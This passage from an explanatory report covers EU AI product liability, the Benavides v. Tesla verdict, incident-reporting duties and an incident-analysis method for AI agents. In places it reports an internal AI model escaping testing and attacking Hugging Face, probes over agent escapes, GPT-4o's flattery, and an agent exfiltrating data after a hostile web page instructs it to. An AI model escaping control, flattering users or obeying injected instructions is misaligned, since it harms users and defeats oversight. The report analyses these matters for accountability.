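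As in the wet forest example, either of two changes would have prevented the injury: the scheduler could have repeated the question when it received a blank, or the speech software could have never sent blanks. Each supplier can therefore truthfully say that a change to the other's component would have prevented the injury.

Anna can sue the company that made the dispenser without settling that argument, because Article 8 makes the company liable for the whole product, including defective components that it chose to build in. If she makes her claim plausible, perhaps with a blood test and a count of the remaining pills, the court can order the company to disclose the dispenser's log. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the log shows a second pill, she can argue that an obvious malfunction caused her overdose. An overdose is the kind of harm one would expect from a dispenser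 that releases too many pills, so the court would presume that the defect caused it.

The company could rebut the claim with a log showing that it released only one pill, which would suggest that Anna took the other from an old bottle. The argument that nobody could have discovered the defect would probably fail, because anyone who tested the two components together with a mumbled answer would have found it.

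Suing the suppliers is harder. Anna would have to prove that a supplier's component was defective and that it made the dispenser defective. Article 7 helps her, since someone who writes scheduling software for a talking device should expect unclear answers. But a supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the dispenser's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. If the manufacturer specified what a blank should mean, it may have to pay alone.

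If the court holds all three companies liable, Article 12 lets Anna collect the full amount from any of them, so she is protected even if one supplier goes bankrupt. The companies can then try to recover money from one another under national law, except that a manufacturer can't recover from a small software supplier if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. The companies still have to settle how to divide responsibility between interacting causes, but Anna doesn't have to wait for that to be paid.

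### Which countries are ready

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Products from before that date stay under the old rules, so courts will have to apply both sets for years. The directive originally read "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither set. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

A directive binds governments, which must pass national laws to carry it out. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, though the country's courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

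Many member states were late in putting the directive into national law, which was due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by late summer, with drafts under way in 12 of the other 24 member states. Germany published its law on 27 October. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

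National laws also differ in how they treat cases with unclear causes. Reed Smith reports that Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and that Hungary limits it for medicines. The directive permits such exceptions. Finland and Sweden also proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complex products. The directive does not clearly permit that, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

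### The proposal the EU dropped

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for *fault-based* claims, in which the claimant must show that someone was careless. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes its purpose as setting common rules for disclosure and the burden of proof when an AI system causes damage. These rules might have helped a company in Hugging Face's position, which cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

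Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak also wants a liability law to cover testing and development, which would include incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules. But that act mainly regulates how companies behave and leaves compensation for victims largely to other laws.

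Italy has partly filled the gap on its own. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts order disclosure of an AI system's logs and risk records in any civil claim for damage from the system's use. In claims for damage from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise.

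### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury dealt with shared causes differently, by giving each party a percentage of the responsibility. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of an Electrek article, describes the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

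In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. The jury set *compensatory* damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses, at about $130 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in *punitive* damages, which are meant to punish, on Tesla alone. Tesla was therefore liable for $243 million, about three quarters of the total award, although the jury assigned it only a third of the responsibility.

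Tesla's 33 percent share reflects the jurors' comparison of how badly each party behaved, not how much of the crash Tesla caused. If the claimants were right about the defects, both the defects and the driver's inattention were probably necessary for the crash. Each would then be a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and their Shapley values would be equal. The jury's figures match neither calculation. Comparing conduct is a reasonable way to divide compensation, but no experiment could show that Tesla's share should be 33 percent rather than 40, a difference of about $9 million.

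The two shares also depend on each other. In answering Tesla's appeal, the victims' side argued that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If the driver looked away partly because he trusted Tesla's claims, some of his 67 percent results from Tesla's conduct, which a single percentage for each party can't show.

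The case is now before a federal appeals court, and no ruling has appeared. In November 2026, Tesla again asked the judges to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness and denying any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, a limit they say the trial court should have applied under Florida law. A limit based on Tesla's percentage share of the compensatory damages would be just under $130 million, but one based on the full amount would be nearly $390 million and would leave the $200 million in punitive damages unchanged.

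Under the EU directive, the victims could have collected all of their compensation from Tesla if they had proved a defect, because the driver was a third party. Tesla could then have sought a contribution from him, as far as national law allows, but would have had to cover his share if he could not pay. Tesla might still have paid much less in total, because the directive provides for compensation, not punishment.

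### Do presumptions make the wrong companies pay?

The law firm Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that the presumptions could seriously weaken the rule that claimants must prove their case. A company that cannot prove what caused an injury could have to pay for it even if the company did not cause it. But the presumptions also help people who cannot prove their case because the company has the evidence. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government defended easier proof by pointing to the growing complexity of products.

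Both sides describe real errors. Suppose a product caused the injury in 60 of 100 similar claims, but nobody can tell which 60. If courts demand firm proof, all the claimants lose, and 60 people bear losses that the product caused. If courts presume causation, all the claimants win, and companies pay in 40 cases where they did no harm.

Now suppose that the companies' logs would let courts decide half of the 100 claims correctly, and that this half contains the same share of valid claims as the whole. If the companies disclose their logs, the courts must still guess about the other 50 claims. They will wrongly reject 30 if they demand proof of causation, or wrongly uphold 20 if they presume it. Disclosure therefore halves the errors under either rule. The presumption determines whether claimants or companies bear the remaining errors, and it gives companies a reason to keep records that could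 clear them.

Speakers at a German parliamentary hearing on product liability reform in April 2026 disagreed mostly about disclosure (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). Julian Kulaga, of the German chambers of industry and commerce, wanted better protection for trade secrets and warned that the reform could make products more expensive. Felix Methmann, of the national consumer federation, wanted injured people to have a right to information before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for this right because he expected companies to show evidence in their favour early, since it could persuade someone to drop a hopeless claim.

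The US Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups made a similar argument against the Tesla verdict, telling the appeals court that it could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of claimants' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Either effect could be real, and one verdict doesn't show which is larger.

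The case for presumptions is strong against a company like OpenAI, which controls the model, the training records and the logs. It is weaker against a small company that builds a product on someone else's model, because that company may understand the model little better than the claimant does. But the small company can still choose a supplier that promises to share records after an accident, which an injured customer cannot do.

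The directive also has a weakness that favours careless companies, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the company has. A company that never recorded what its AI system did has nothing to disclose, so it may avoid the presumption that applies when companies withhold evidence. The claimant could still rely on the presumption for complex products, but may struggle to show without a log that a defect was even likely.

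### Duties to report incidents

Other laws require companies to report and explain failures whether or not anyone sues. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

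As adopted in 2024, Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, to report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner after a death. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes. This is sensible because a quick repair can destroy evidence. But the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq, they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

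It is disputed whether the reporting duty covers the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 applies to models on the market, whereas the model behind most of the attack was internal. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the act more broadly, saying that it does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt this. On the narrow reading, Article 55 would not require a company to report an accident with its most dangerous model if it had never released that model.

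The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties. The third draft included requests for a "root cause analysis" of each incident and the chain of events that led to it, and the final version kept both. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use. Without that guidance, a company could give one plausible cause and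 stop. OpenAI's first explanation of GPT-4o's flattery named only one cause, and it might have satisfied the code.

### Which records investigators need

Ezell and colleagues propose a more systematic method. They adapt it from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes and do not stop at the last mistake. They sort the possible causes of an incident with an AI agent into three groups:

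- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing a hostile instruction.
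- *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain, and the other two kinds of factor help to produce them.

In one example from Ezell and colleagues, an agent reads a hostile web page and sends private information to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and poor filtering of what the agent reads is a system factor. Developers could improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent could block dangerous sites. Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. A badly chosen reward signal, for instance, is part of the system but also defines the task. They care more about finding something to fix than about choosing the right label.

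The method produces hypotheses, and investigators need records to test them. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Some of this would go into every incident report. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the rest and provide it when investigators asked. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack these records, because reporting is voluntary and an agent's written reasoning or browser history can be sensitive.

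Investigators need different records for different failures. A full activity log would have helped with the caching fault in Claude Code, but it could not have explained GPT-4o's flattery, which began in training. Access to the system matters most for testing a hypothesis, but the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack did not have access to the main model. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, including what engineers asked the agents to do. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to The Next Web.

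Surprisingly, none of the framework's three groups is about supervision, although the aviation method that Ezell and colleagues describe has separate levels for the organisation's influence and for poor supervision. An investigator who followed the framework closely could explain the Hugging Face attack in detail without asking why on-call staff had advised on 27 June that an ExploitGym run did not need to stop.
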